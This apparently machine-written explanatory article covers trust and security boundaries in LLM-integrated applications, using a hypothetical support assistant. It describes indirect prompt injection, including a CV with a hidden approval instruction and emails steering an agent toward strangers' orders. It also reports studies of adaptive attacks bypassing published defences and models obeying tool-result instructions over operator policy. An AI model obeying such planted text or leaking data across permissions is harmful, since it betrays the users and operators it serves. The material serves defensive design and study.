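# Trust and Security Boundaries in LLM-Integrated Applications: Why They Go Undocumented and How to Map Them

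## What a trust boundary is and how a language model changes it

An LLM-integrated application sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the model's output to answer someone or take an action. The text usually comes from several sources, such as the developer's instructions, a user's question, company documents, emails and database records. The people who supply this text have different permissions, and the developer has reason to trust some of them more than others. Security engineers call the points where these differences meet *trust boundaries*. Ordinary software can enforce many of these boundaries dependably, but several of the methods it uses require a program to distinguish commands from data, which a language model cannot reliably do.

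### Principals, boundaries and enforcement points

A *principal* is a person, organisation or program whose authority or interests are treated as separate from others'. In a web shop, the customer, the warehouse staff and the payment company are separate principals because each is allowed to do things the others are not. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that different principals can influence or read. It is also a *security boundary* if a mechanism enforces a stated rule there. The component that checks the rule and can refuse passage is the *enforcement point*, such as a login page that rejects wrong passwords. A sign asking visitors to keep out of a stockroom marks a trust boundary but not a security boundary, because it cannot stop anyone from entering.

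Usage of the term "trust boundary" varies widely, even within one company. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide to threat modelling (working out from a description of a system what could go wrong with it), defines a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust. Examples of such areas are the public internet and a private network, two operating-system processes, or containers (isolated environments in which programs run on a shared machine). Designers draw the boundary to remind themselves that calls crossing it often need authentication and authorisation, and that data crossing it may need validation.

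The Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws get a security update, defines a security boundary in nearly the same words, as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The difference is that Microsoft says it intends to fix violations of a security boundary if they are severe enough. The centre's servicing criteria for Windows list ten boundaries with a goal for each, and a component not on the list is by default not a boundary. Windows Server Containers are on a separate list of non-boundaries because they share a kernel (the core of the operating system) and Microsoft does not intend them to hold tenants who are hostile to one another. A designer can therefore be right to draw a trust boundary around such a container even if the response centre is also right that the container wall is not a security boundary.

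Adam Shostack, who trains people in threat modelling, dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he argues that companies should commit to the boundaries they define and publicly abandon those that prove indefensible. *Threat Model Thursday*, on the same blog, starts from three meanings that Laurens Sion and colleagues set out in 2020 (levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, and information about deployment) and adds a fourth, a separation of principals by some control. Read strictly, Shostack's fourth meaning creates a related problem, because there is no boundary where the control is missing. The security consultancy Trail of Bits (2025) avoids this by placing a trust boundary wherever security controls gate, or should gate, a connection between components.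 Diagrams can then show where controls are missing, which is the main reason to keep "trust boundary" as the broader term and "security boundary" as the narrower one.

The most common definition among practitioners is different again and treats a trust boundary as a grouping of things that share the same level of trust. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* cites a 2024–2025 survey in which 64% of people chose this definition and 72% of organisations used trust boundaries in their models. The survey was small, covering 60-odd organisations according to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*. One participant in the Threat Modeling Connect discussion replied that a boundary can only be the dividing line between regions. The grouping definition works well enough for a network diagram but badly for a language model, which receives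 the developer's instructions and a stranger's email in one text. A boundary drawn around that text would contain material with different levels of trust.

### Two questions about the same data

Every trust boundary raises the questions of who can influence the data (*integrity*) and who may read it (*confidentiality*). Threat modellers often start with integrity. Security Innovation's *Create a Threat Model Step 3* (2011), for instance, tells designers to consider for each subsystem whether they trust the upstream data flow or user input. Confidentiality concerns where the data goes downstream. The Microsoft threat-modelling guidance gives the example of sovereign clouds, which must store data only within their own trust boundaries.

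Who may read a piece of data and who may write it are separate questions. Anyone may read a press release, but only a few people may change it. Anyone with an email account can write a customer complaint, but only the support staff should read it. A control that answers one question can leave the other unanswered. For example, a digital signature shows who wrote a document but does not hide its contents.

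*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) applies confidentiality and integrity to applications built on language models. Its confidentiality objective covers system prompts, credentials and proprietary documents as well as user data. Its integrity objective covers retrieved text, tool-call arguments, logs and stored memories. The survey lists six other objectives, including availability and fairness, but confidentiality and integrity are the two most directly tied to a boundary between principals.

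### A boundary that code can hold

A web form shows how ordinary software handles the first question. A visitor types a name into a shop's website, and a program on the shop's server looks up the account by sending the database a command in a language called SQL. If the program pastes the visitor's text directly into the command, the database receives one string and interprets all of it as SQL. A visitor can then change what the command does by typing fragments of SQL, an attack called SQL injection.

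The remedy that OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* puts first is the parameterised query (OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes security guidance). The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a placeholder for the value:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program passes the visitor's text separately, after the code has fixed what counts as a command. The database only compares that text with the stored names, so if someone types SQL, the database treats it as a name and finds no matching row. The rule at this boundary is that a value never becomes a command. The enforcement point is the database's handling of parameters, so nobody has to guess which inputs are hostile. For parts of a query that cannot use a placeholder, such as a table name, OWASP advises developers to map the visitor's choice to a name already written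 in the code.

A parameterised query does not check whose balance the visitor may see. OWASP warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that the application is authorised to use but the attacker is not. Another customer's name is a valid value, and the application's database account may have permission to read every row. Confidentiality therefore needs a separate check, because the program has more authority than the person using it.

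### The confused deputy

A program in that position can become a *confused deputy*, which means that someone who lacks the program's authority gets the program to use it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

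Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some users might have good reason to write there, and the directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to amend the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code was correct until the operators added the licence, so a change of permissions alone created the vulnerability.

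Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who wants output in a particular file gives the compiler a capability for that file, so the compiler doesn't need to use its own authority.

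### The parts of an LLM-integrated application

A hypothetical company has a support assistant that staff can ask questions. The assistant reads customer emails, searches internal documents, queries the order database, keeps notes from one session to the next and sends replies. Its model is hosted, meaning it runs on an outside provider's computers, and the provider logs the prompts it receives.

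For each call to the model, the application assembles a single text, the *context*, which contains everything the model receives. It begins with the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which might say that the assistant handles orders and returns and must be polite. Next come the staff member's question, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever else the application has gathered. The application gathers some of this material by *retrieval*, which means searching a document store and adding the results to the context. In the usual design, described in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a retriever converts the query into a list of numbers called an embedding, finds the stored passages with the nearest embeddings, and appends their text.

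A *tool* is a function that the application runs at the model's request. The model produces structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments, ordinary code runs the function, and the result goes back into the context. The application accesses the order database on the model's behalf, using the company's credentials, which usually give access to much more than one customer's order. The developer of the support assistant wrote its tools in-house, but many applications get theirs from *MCP servers*. These are programs that offer tools to models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and describe each tool in natural language. The descriptions also enter the context, so the tool vendor is another principal that can influence it.

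The assistant's principals are the developer, the staff who use it, the customers (in practice anyone who can send the company an email), the people who write the internal documents, and the model's provider. A *source* is a place where data enters the application, and a *sink* is a place where data is acted on or leaves. The assistant has six sources and four sinks.

| Place | Role | What passes there |
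|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Source | The developer's standing instructions |
| Staff question | Source | What an employee types |
| Customer email | Source | Whatever the sender chose to write |
| Internal documents | Source | Passages that retrieval selects |
| Order database | Source | Records that a query returns |
| Saved notes | Source | Text kept from earlier sessions |
| Database query | Sink | A request that runs on the company's credentials |
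| Email reply | Sink | A message to someone outside the company |
| Saved notes | Sink | Text that later sessions will load |
| Provider's log | Sink | A copy of the prompts, on another company's systems |

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text from a less trusted source that a model follows as an instruction. It is *indirect* when the text comes from content the model reads rather than from the user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate who has never had access to the system hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

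The name "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, invites comparison with SQL injection. Both attacks are possible because a program joins its own instructions to someone else's text. Placeholders can protect a web form because the database treats commands and values differently. A language model has no such distinction built in and only continues the text it has, so there is no placeholder to put the email into. David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be fixed by redesigning how it received its authority, but David C argues that with a model, developers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

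Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe as inducing a model to violate safety policies. A jailbreak can be the aim of an injection, but an injected email that gets the support assistant to look up a stranger's order need not violate any safety policy, because looking up orders is the assistant's job. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also point out that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an application with permission to write to a database, so the seriousness of an injection depends on the application around the model.

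### Who chooses the next step

Much depends on whether the developer or the model decides what happens next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a system a workflow if predefined code paths connect the models and tools, and an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools. Others define "agent" differently. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the term assume everyone shares their definition, and praises Anthropic for stating one. From here on, *agent* means an application in which the model chooses the next step and the tools to call.

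The support assistant could work either way. As a fixed sequence, it might run like this:

1. Code loads a customer's email and asks the model to extract the order number.
2. Code checks that the answer has the form of an order number and that the order belongs to the sender, then runs one prepared query.
3. Code gives the model the email and the order record and asks for a draft reply.
4. Code sends the draft to the address the email came from.

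An injected instruction in the email can still produce a wrong order number here, which step 2 may catch, or a misleading reply, which nothing catches. It cannot add a step, and it cannot exploit the internal documents or saved notes because they are never in the context. Anyone reading the code can list every point where data crosses from one principal's reach to another's.

As an agent, the assistant receives the email and a set of tools, then runs in a loop. The model requests a tool, the application runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model makes its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. The number of steps varies, so one email might lead to a single database query and a reply, while another leads to three document searches, two queries and a saved note. People build agents for this flexibility, and Anthropic's *Building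 Effective AI Agents* describes them as adapting to feedback from their environment. But the support assistant's feedback consists largely of customer emails, documents and database records, so the people who wrote those texts have some influence over which tool runs next and with what arguments.

In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* (2023), the consultant GTKlondike diagrams an application with three trust boundaries, each with the model on one side: between outside sources and the model, between the model and the server's functions, and between the model and private data. GTKlondike treats the first as a boundary in both directions, because a person who can influence the model's input can also influence its output, which may reach somebody else. Dehghantanha counts the model's weights and the system prompt among the components on which the whole system's security depends, but advises developers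 to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before anything executes it.

In the web shop, the visitor's text went to one place in one command. In the agent version of the support assistant, the model reads all six sources and influences all four sinks. That creates 24 possible routes, and the model itself enforces no rule on any of them.

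## Instructions and data inside the prompt

The support assistant's model cannot enforce a boundary between its sources and its sinks because every source reaches it in a single sequence, with the developer's instructions and a customer's email as the same kind of input. Model providers and researchers have tried to create a boundary inside that sequence by marking the text, training the model and screening its input. These methods have made prompt injection much less likely to succeed, and on some standard tests the best 2026 models now fail a few per cent of the time or less. However, attackers who keep adapting to a defence still get through, and nobody can predict how often.

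### From separate messages to one sequence

To call its model, the support assistant sends the provider a list of messages. Each message has text and a *role*, such as system, user, tool or assistant (the model's own earlier output). At this stage the boundaries between messages are clear, because each message is a separate record and ordinary code can tell them apart.

Suppose a staff member wants a draft reply to a customer whose kettle has not arrived. The list might contain:

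| Role | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions to handle orders and returns and to write in English | Developer |
| User | The request for a draft, followed by a retrieved passage that tells staff to offer a refund if a parcel is more than ten days late | Staff member, then whoever wrote the internal document |
| Tool | An email that asks where the kettle is and requests an answer in French | Customer |
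| Tool | The order record, with its dispatch date | Order database |

The second message already has two authors under one role, because many applications paste retrieved passages into the user's message. The provider's software then turns the list into something the model can process:

1. A *chat template* writes the list out as one string. It puts a marker before each message to name the role and another marker after it. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.
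2. A tokeniser cuts the string into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or markers, each represented by a number.
3. The model calculates from the whole sequence how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

After the second step, the roles are marked only by a few extra tokens. In a database, a parser determines what counts as a command before anything runs. The third step has no equivalent, and no code prevents the model from following instructions in the text after a tool marker. The marker affects the output only as much as the model learned to respond to it in training.

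Code can control where the markers go. The provider's software can reserve certain tokens for them, so that if a customer types the same characters in an email, the software treats them as ordinary text. But code can't control how much weight the model gives to a marker.

The kettle example also shows why "never follow instructions found in data" would be a poor rule. The company wants the assistant to follow the refund policy in the retrieved passage, and may or may not want the assistant to answer in French. A name typed into a web form never needs to act as a command, but documents and emails often contain legitimate requests, and someone has to decide which ones the assistant should follow.

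### How much a role marker counts

Roles began as a formatting convention. Early models given a question might continue with another question, so people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" to get an answer (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Providers later replaced the typed labels with formal markers and came to rely on them for security as well.

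*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) choose between conflicting instructions. In one trial, which involved no attack, five sources each asked for a different capitalisation style in the field names of a data file: the operator's policy and a configuration file (both in the system message), the user, a tool result and a saved note. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result, which should have had the least authority.

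Across almost 1.9 million replies, an instruction's position often mattered more than the role of the message containing it. When two instructions in the same message conflicted, models followed the first one 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model usually followed the later instructions. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, compliance with the policy was 6 to 49 percentage points lower when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's policy in most conflicts, so training can make role markers strongly affect which instruction a model follows. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict.

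To look for the cause, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise, from the internal states of four open-weight models, which role marker enclosed a piece of text. The training text was identical under every marker, so the classifiers could not rely on its wording. The researchers then put real users' messages inside tool markers. On average, the classifiers still gave a 76 to 88% probability that the text belonged to the user, and never more than 20% that it belonged to a tool. These models therefore represent text that reads like a user's request in much the same way whether or not it carries a user's marker.

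This measure also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted request succeeded 2% of the time when it scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. The result fits what Laddha and colleagues observed from outside the models, that a marker is one cue among several. Whoever writes an email controls most of the other cues. The four models tested are mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better.

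### Delimiters and boundary tags

The easiest response is for the developer to add more cues, such as tags around each email and an instruction to treat the contents as information only. David C, who compared prompt injection with SQL injection in an article for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts that marking data this way makes attacks harder.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework around the idea. The framework puts user input and tool results inside separate tags and adds standing instructions to distrust the contents. It can also attach an *integrity hash*, a short code calculated from a message's content, origin and other details. Ordinary software can verify the hash before the model runs and reject a message that someone has altered.

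The hash check is a real enforcement point, but it only enforces that the text has not changed in transit, so a hostile email that arrives unaltered passes. The outcome then depends on how the model responds to the tags. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the instructions differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. They say the instructions significantly reduce attack success, but give no measured rates.

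### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Providers can also train the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which instructions from a more trusted role override conflicting ones from a less trusted role. OpenAI's order, from most to least trusted, is system, developer, user, tool, where "system" means the model provider and "developer" means the company building the application.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let B be the set of responses still allowed, which at the start includes every possible response. The rule then goes down the ranking, and each role's instructions define a set C of responses that would satisfy them:

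```
new B = B ∩ C   if at least one response is in both sets
new B = B       otherwise
```

In the kettle example, the developer's instruction allows only English replies, so the rule excludes the customer's request for French. But suppose the email asks the assistant to include the delivery address of somebody else's order. If neither the developer nor the staff member has ruled this out, the request doesn't conflict with their instructions, and the rule as written allows it. The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions but doesn't establish whether the person asking is entitled to the answer. A developer can add prohibitions to the system prompt, but only for requests they have thought of.

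To train the rule into GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks whose outcome a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote the conflicting lower-priority messages and could test each attempt against the model in training. Robustness, the share of cases in which the response satisfied the higher-priority instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about 12% of cases still failed. The training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer instructions, and the trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat quality.

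### Training on structured queries

A related method, StruQ (short for "structured queries"), is meant to give the model something closer to a database placeholder. The application puts the developer's instruction and the outside text into separate parts of a fixed format. The trainers fine-tune the model (train it further on examples) to follow only the instruction part.

Other researchers mark the distinction between instructions and data on every token, not just at the edges of a message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two such methods. One adds a learned signal for the token's rank in the hierarchy, and the other rotates the list of numbers that represents each data token, neither of which a customer can do by typing text into an email.

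These methods give the model more reliable information about where text came from. The model still has to learn how to use that information, and training covers only a sample of the texts it will process. A company that rents a hosted model, as the support assistant's owner does, usually has to accept the provider's training.

### Injection detectors

A detector is a separate program, usually a small trained classifier, that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an injection. Unlike a tag, it can keep text out of the prompt, so it meets the definition of an enforcement point. It blocks text that scores above some threshold, but the developer wants to ensure that a customer's email never determines whose records the assistant looks up. A harmful request worded like an ordinary one can pass the detector and still break the developer's rule.

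Blocking can also keep the assistant from doing its job. If the detector discards a suspicious email, the assistant loses the customer's question along with the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which a detector called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than a newly trained model, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16% of the time. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

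### Attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker sees the defence and adapts to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve published defences, ten meant to prevent or detect prompt injection and two meant to prevent jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the attack most likely to work.

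The team could use four kinds of attack. Three were automated: gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations; reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves through feedback; and a search that repeatedly mutates and selects promising texts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants. The team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence holds, not how much computing power it takes to break.

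| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains on structured queries | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the intended instruction | 96% |
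| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains against harmful outputs | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. On a subset of scenarios used to compare people with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

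Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because each came from a different test. Some of the attackers also had help that an email sender would lack, such as a detector's confidence score after every attempt. The high percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack on the support assistant would succeed, but they are good evidence that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks does not carry over to an adaptive attacker.

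### The argument that no boundary exists

David C argues, independently of these scores, that the model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, detection, training and marking all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every mitigation, and to reconsider using a language model if they cannot tolerate that risk.

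Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *From Models to Services*, which maps the security of hosted models. They identify five trust boundaries, including those between customers who share a provider's machines and between the customer and the provider. Another, inside the context, separates the developer's system prompt, the user's input and third-party content. They state that this boundary, unlike the other four, "has no enforcement point in current models", because all three are tokens in the same sequence.

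The statement is a starting assumption in Zhou and colleagues' system model, not an experimental finding. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made the same point at a security conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Their agreement adds little independent evidence because both reason from the same fact about how models process text. That fact means nothing in the design guarantees that instructions and data stay separate, but it doesn't establish how well a trained model might separate them in practice.

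### The case for training

Providers have made progress in resisting prompt injection in practice. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 system card (the provider's published safety report) for Opus 5, which gives a prompt injection success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. On the same benchmark, the rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded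 in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software.

Newer models from other companies have also reached low rates:

- OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. For attacks in the user's own message the figure was 99.99%.
- Gray Swan's public tracker puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time.
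- Researchers trained small models with a system called PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the model to check each action against the user's request. Help Net Security reports that standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times got through in up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen for their difficulty, and one trained model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

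Not all models are equally prone to the failures that Nasr and colleagues found. A developer who moves the support assistant from a weak model to a strong one may cut the success rate of a typical attack by a factor of ten or more.

The rates still depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Low rates can also reflect weak test attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an Anthropic coding agent that recorded a rate of 0.00%, and a researcher's targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. PromptArmor, which sells AI security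 products, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark.

### Does imperfect mean insecure?

Occasional failures do not by themselves show that the model provides no security boundary, because every security mechanism sometimes fails. Microsoft issues Windows updates to fix holes in boundaries it intends to defend, and those still count as security boundaries.

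A probabilistic failure rate is not a problem in itself either. A thief guessing a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance per guess. If the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the total chance is at most 3 in 10,000. The bank can calculate that limit in advance, and it applies to every thief who has to guess, however clever.

An injection rate, by contrast, records how often certain attacks worked on certain tasks, and a better attack can raise it. Even the result of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% on similar scenarios, by the usual statistical rule for samples with no failures. It sets no upper limit on the failure rate for new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

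The difference matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each hostile email had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 emails would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower because some tasks withstand every attempt. The 4.7% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 would have grown to 99% after 100 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. The real chance could also be higher because an attacker can learn from failures. The company cannot easily lock out a sender after three tries, since anyone can open a new email account.

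Repairs are also less predictable. Replacing a pasted-together SQL command with a parameterised query fixes that vulnerability, but retraining a model on successful attacks changes its behaviour everywhere, and not always for the better. In the experiments behind PIPETTE, researchers trained one model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282. New attacks hijacked the first model in up to 19 of 40 tasks and the second in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words.

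David C and Zhou and colleagues are therefore right in their conclusion, but for a narrower reason than unreliability. No component inside the model checks a stated rule independently of the attacker's text, and nobody can put a limit on the failure rate when the attacker chooses that text freely. If a future training method provided such a limit, and it was low enough for the task, a model could count as a security boundary even though it sometimes failed.

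The support assistant can reasonably rely on the model's training to decide whether to answer in French, because a wrong choice does little harm. But it needs a check in ordinary code to stop a customer's email from bringing up a stranger's order, and that check must give the same result regardless of the model's input.

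## Permissions lost in retrieval, memory and logs

Internal documents need the same kind of check as customer orders, but they are harder to protect because the support assistant keeps copying them. An access rule normally applies to a storage location, not to the text, so a copy in a new location comes under whatever rule applies there. Developers have good methods for carrying permissions into a search index, but answers, saved notes, logs and caches each need their own check. Some of these copies also let an outsider influence what the assistant tells other people.

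### One document and its copies

Suppose the company's product safety team writes a memo about a faulty kettle that the company will recall next month. The memo's *access list*, the record of which people and groups may open it, names the team's four members. The assistant can then copy all or part of the memo to five other places.

| Copy | How it arises | Who can read it if nobody adds a check |
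|---|---|---|
| Original | The team saves the memo in the document store | The four team members |
| Index | A program cuts the memo into passages, called chunks, and stores them for searching | Anyone who asks the assistant a related question |
| Context | The application adds a matching passage to the prompt | The model's provider, and anyone who can get the model to repeat it |
| Answer | The model uses the passage in its reply | The person who asked, and anyone who receives the reply |
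| Saved note | The assistant records that the kettle has a fault | Anyone whose later session loads the note |
| Log | The application and the provider record the prompt and the answer | Anyone with access to either log |

Only the original document automatically keeps the team's access rule. The indexing program needs permission to read every document it indexes, so an assistant that searches the index for anyone who asks is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

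### Filtering before or after the search

A search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write out the condition that a secure search has to meet. A question q from user u should return document d only if:

```
relevance(q, d) > θ   and   permission(u, d) = permit
```

Here θ is the lowest relevance the search accepts. A developer can either apply the permission test first, so that the search considers only passages the user may read, or rank all passages and then discard the forbidden ones.

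Arceo and Narsing tested such a check with three invented tenants (customers or departments that share a system but not their data), each with 100 documents. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. The search returned at least one forbidden passage in 98 to 100% of probes without the permission check and in none with it. Both results are unsurprising, since the probes asked for forbidden material and the documents were correctly labeled. A second test, with 90 prompt injections, is more informative. Without the check, the injections retrieved another tenant's data 62 to 80% of the time. They never did so with the check, because it ran in ordinary code that the injected text could not affect. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

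Filtering after the search can make the assistant much less useful. If the 25 passages most similar to a question all belong to other people, the filter discards them and the user gets nothing, even if a permitted passage ranks lower. In Arceo and Narsing's synthetic test, which fetched five times as many results as it needed, the share of relevant permitted passages found fell from 100% with 100 passages in the index to 0.2% with 50,000.

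Filtering after retrieval is also less secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it insufficient alone, because the store has already released the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, also finds late checks far riskier than early ones and says that checks inside the database engine eliminate leakage between tenants.

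That last claim is too strong. It rests on Arceo and Narsing's work, which explicitly excludes leaks through timing, and on *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026). *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that such leaks can be serious in ordinary databases. For speed, PostgreSQL sometimes runs a user's query over hidden rows before applying its access rule. The query takes longer when hidden rows match, so a user who can send many precise queries can reconstruct those rows from response times. In the text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, relevance scores revealed hidden words.

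A separate index for each group avoids both problems, because each index contains only passages that the group may read. But a document that five groups may read needs five copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends separate indexes only for the most sensitive material, and filtering both before and after the search for everything else.

### Who applies the filter

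It also matters where the code for the order database's check goes. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that if each tool adds its own filter, n tools that use m tables have up to n × m places where a programmer can forget it, or up to 96 with eight tools and twelve tables. If a programmer forgets a filter, the tool returns someone else's data without raising an error.

The remedy is to enforce the rule in the database, below the tools. The assistant's database account gets no access to the tables, only to *views*, which are stored queries that include the filter. Even if a tool's author forgot about permissions, the tool can't read another customer's order. For each request, application code must identify the customer to the database using a verified identity, not the model's output.

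Some researchers have had a model apply the access rule. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy on synthetic roles and documents, and describes this as too low for deployment. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that decide whether a user's role permits a database query, and found that the models that leaked less also tended to refuse more legitimate requests. A model can help find documents with suspicious permissions, but it is a poor substitute for code, which can look up permissions exactly.

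Even an exact filter can check the wrong person's permissions. If a member of the safety team asks for a draft reply to a customer, the filter correctly allows the recall memo, but the reply could then disclose the memo's contents to the customer. *Protection Is Not One Event* notes that preventing unauthorised retrieval does not control what the system discloses when the user is authorised. For customer replies, the retrieval code could search only documents that customers may see, but the model would then write the draft without internal guidance such as the refund policy. Otherwise, the enforcement point has to be a check on the outgoing message.

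### Copied access lists and later changes

Filtering before a search requires an index that records who may read each passage. Developers usually copy the access list from the document store along with the text. Microsoft's instructions for indexing SharePoint, its document-sharing service, require every chunk to include the list because the filter applies to each chunk separately.

Copied permission lists go out of date. Suppose the safety team's memo inherits its permissions from a folder, and the company removes a contractor from that folder. In the preview version that Microsoft documents, the indexing program picks up permission changes made on the file itself at its next successful run, but not those made on a parent folder or site. Until an administrator requests a resynchronisation, the index applies the old list and the contractor can still get the memo through the assistant. Copies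 can also be incomplete. Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and warns that search may not enforce any beyond that.

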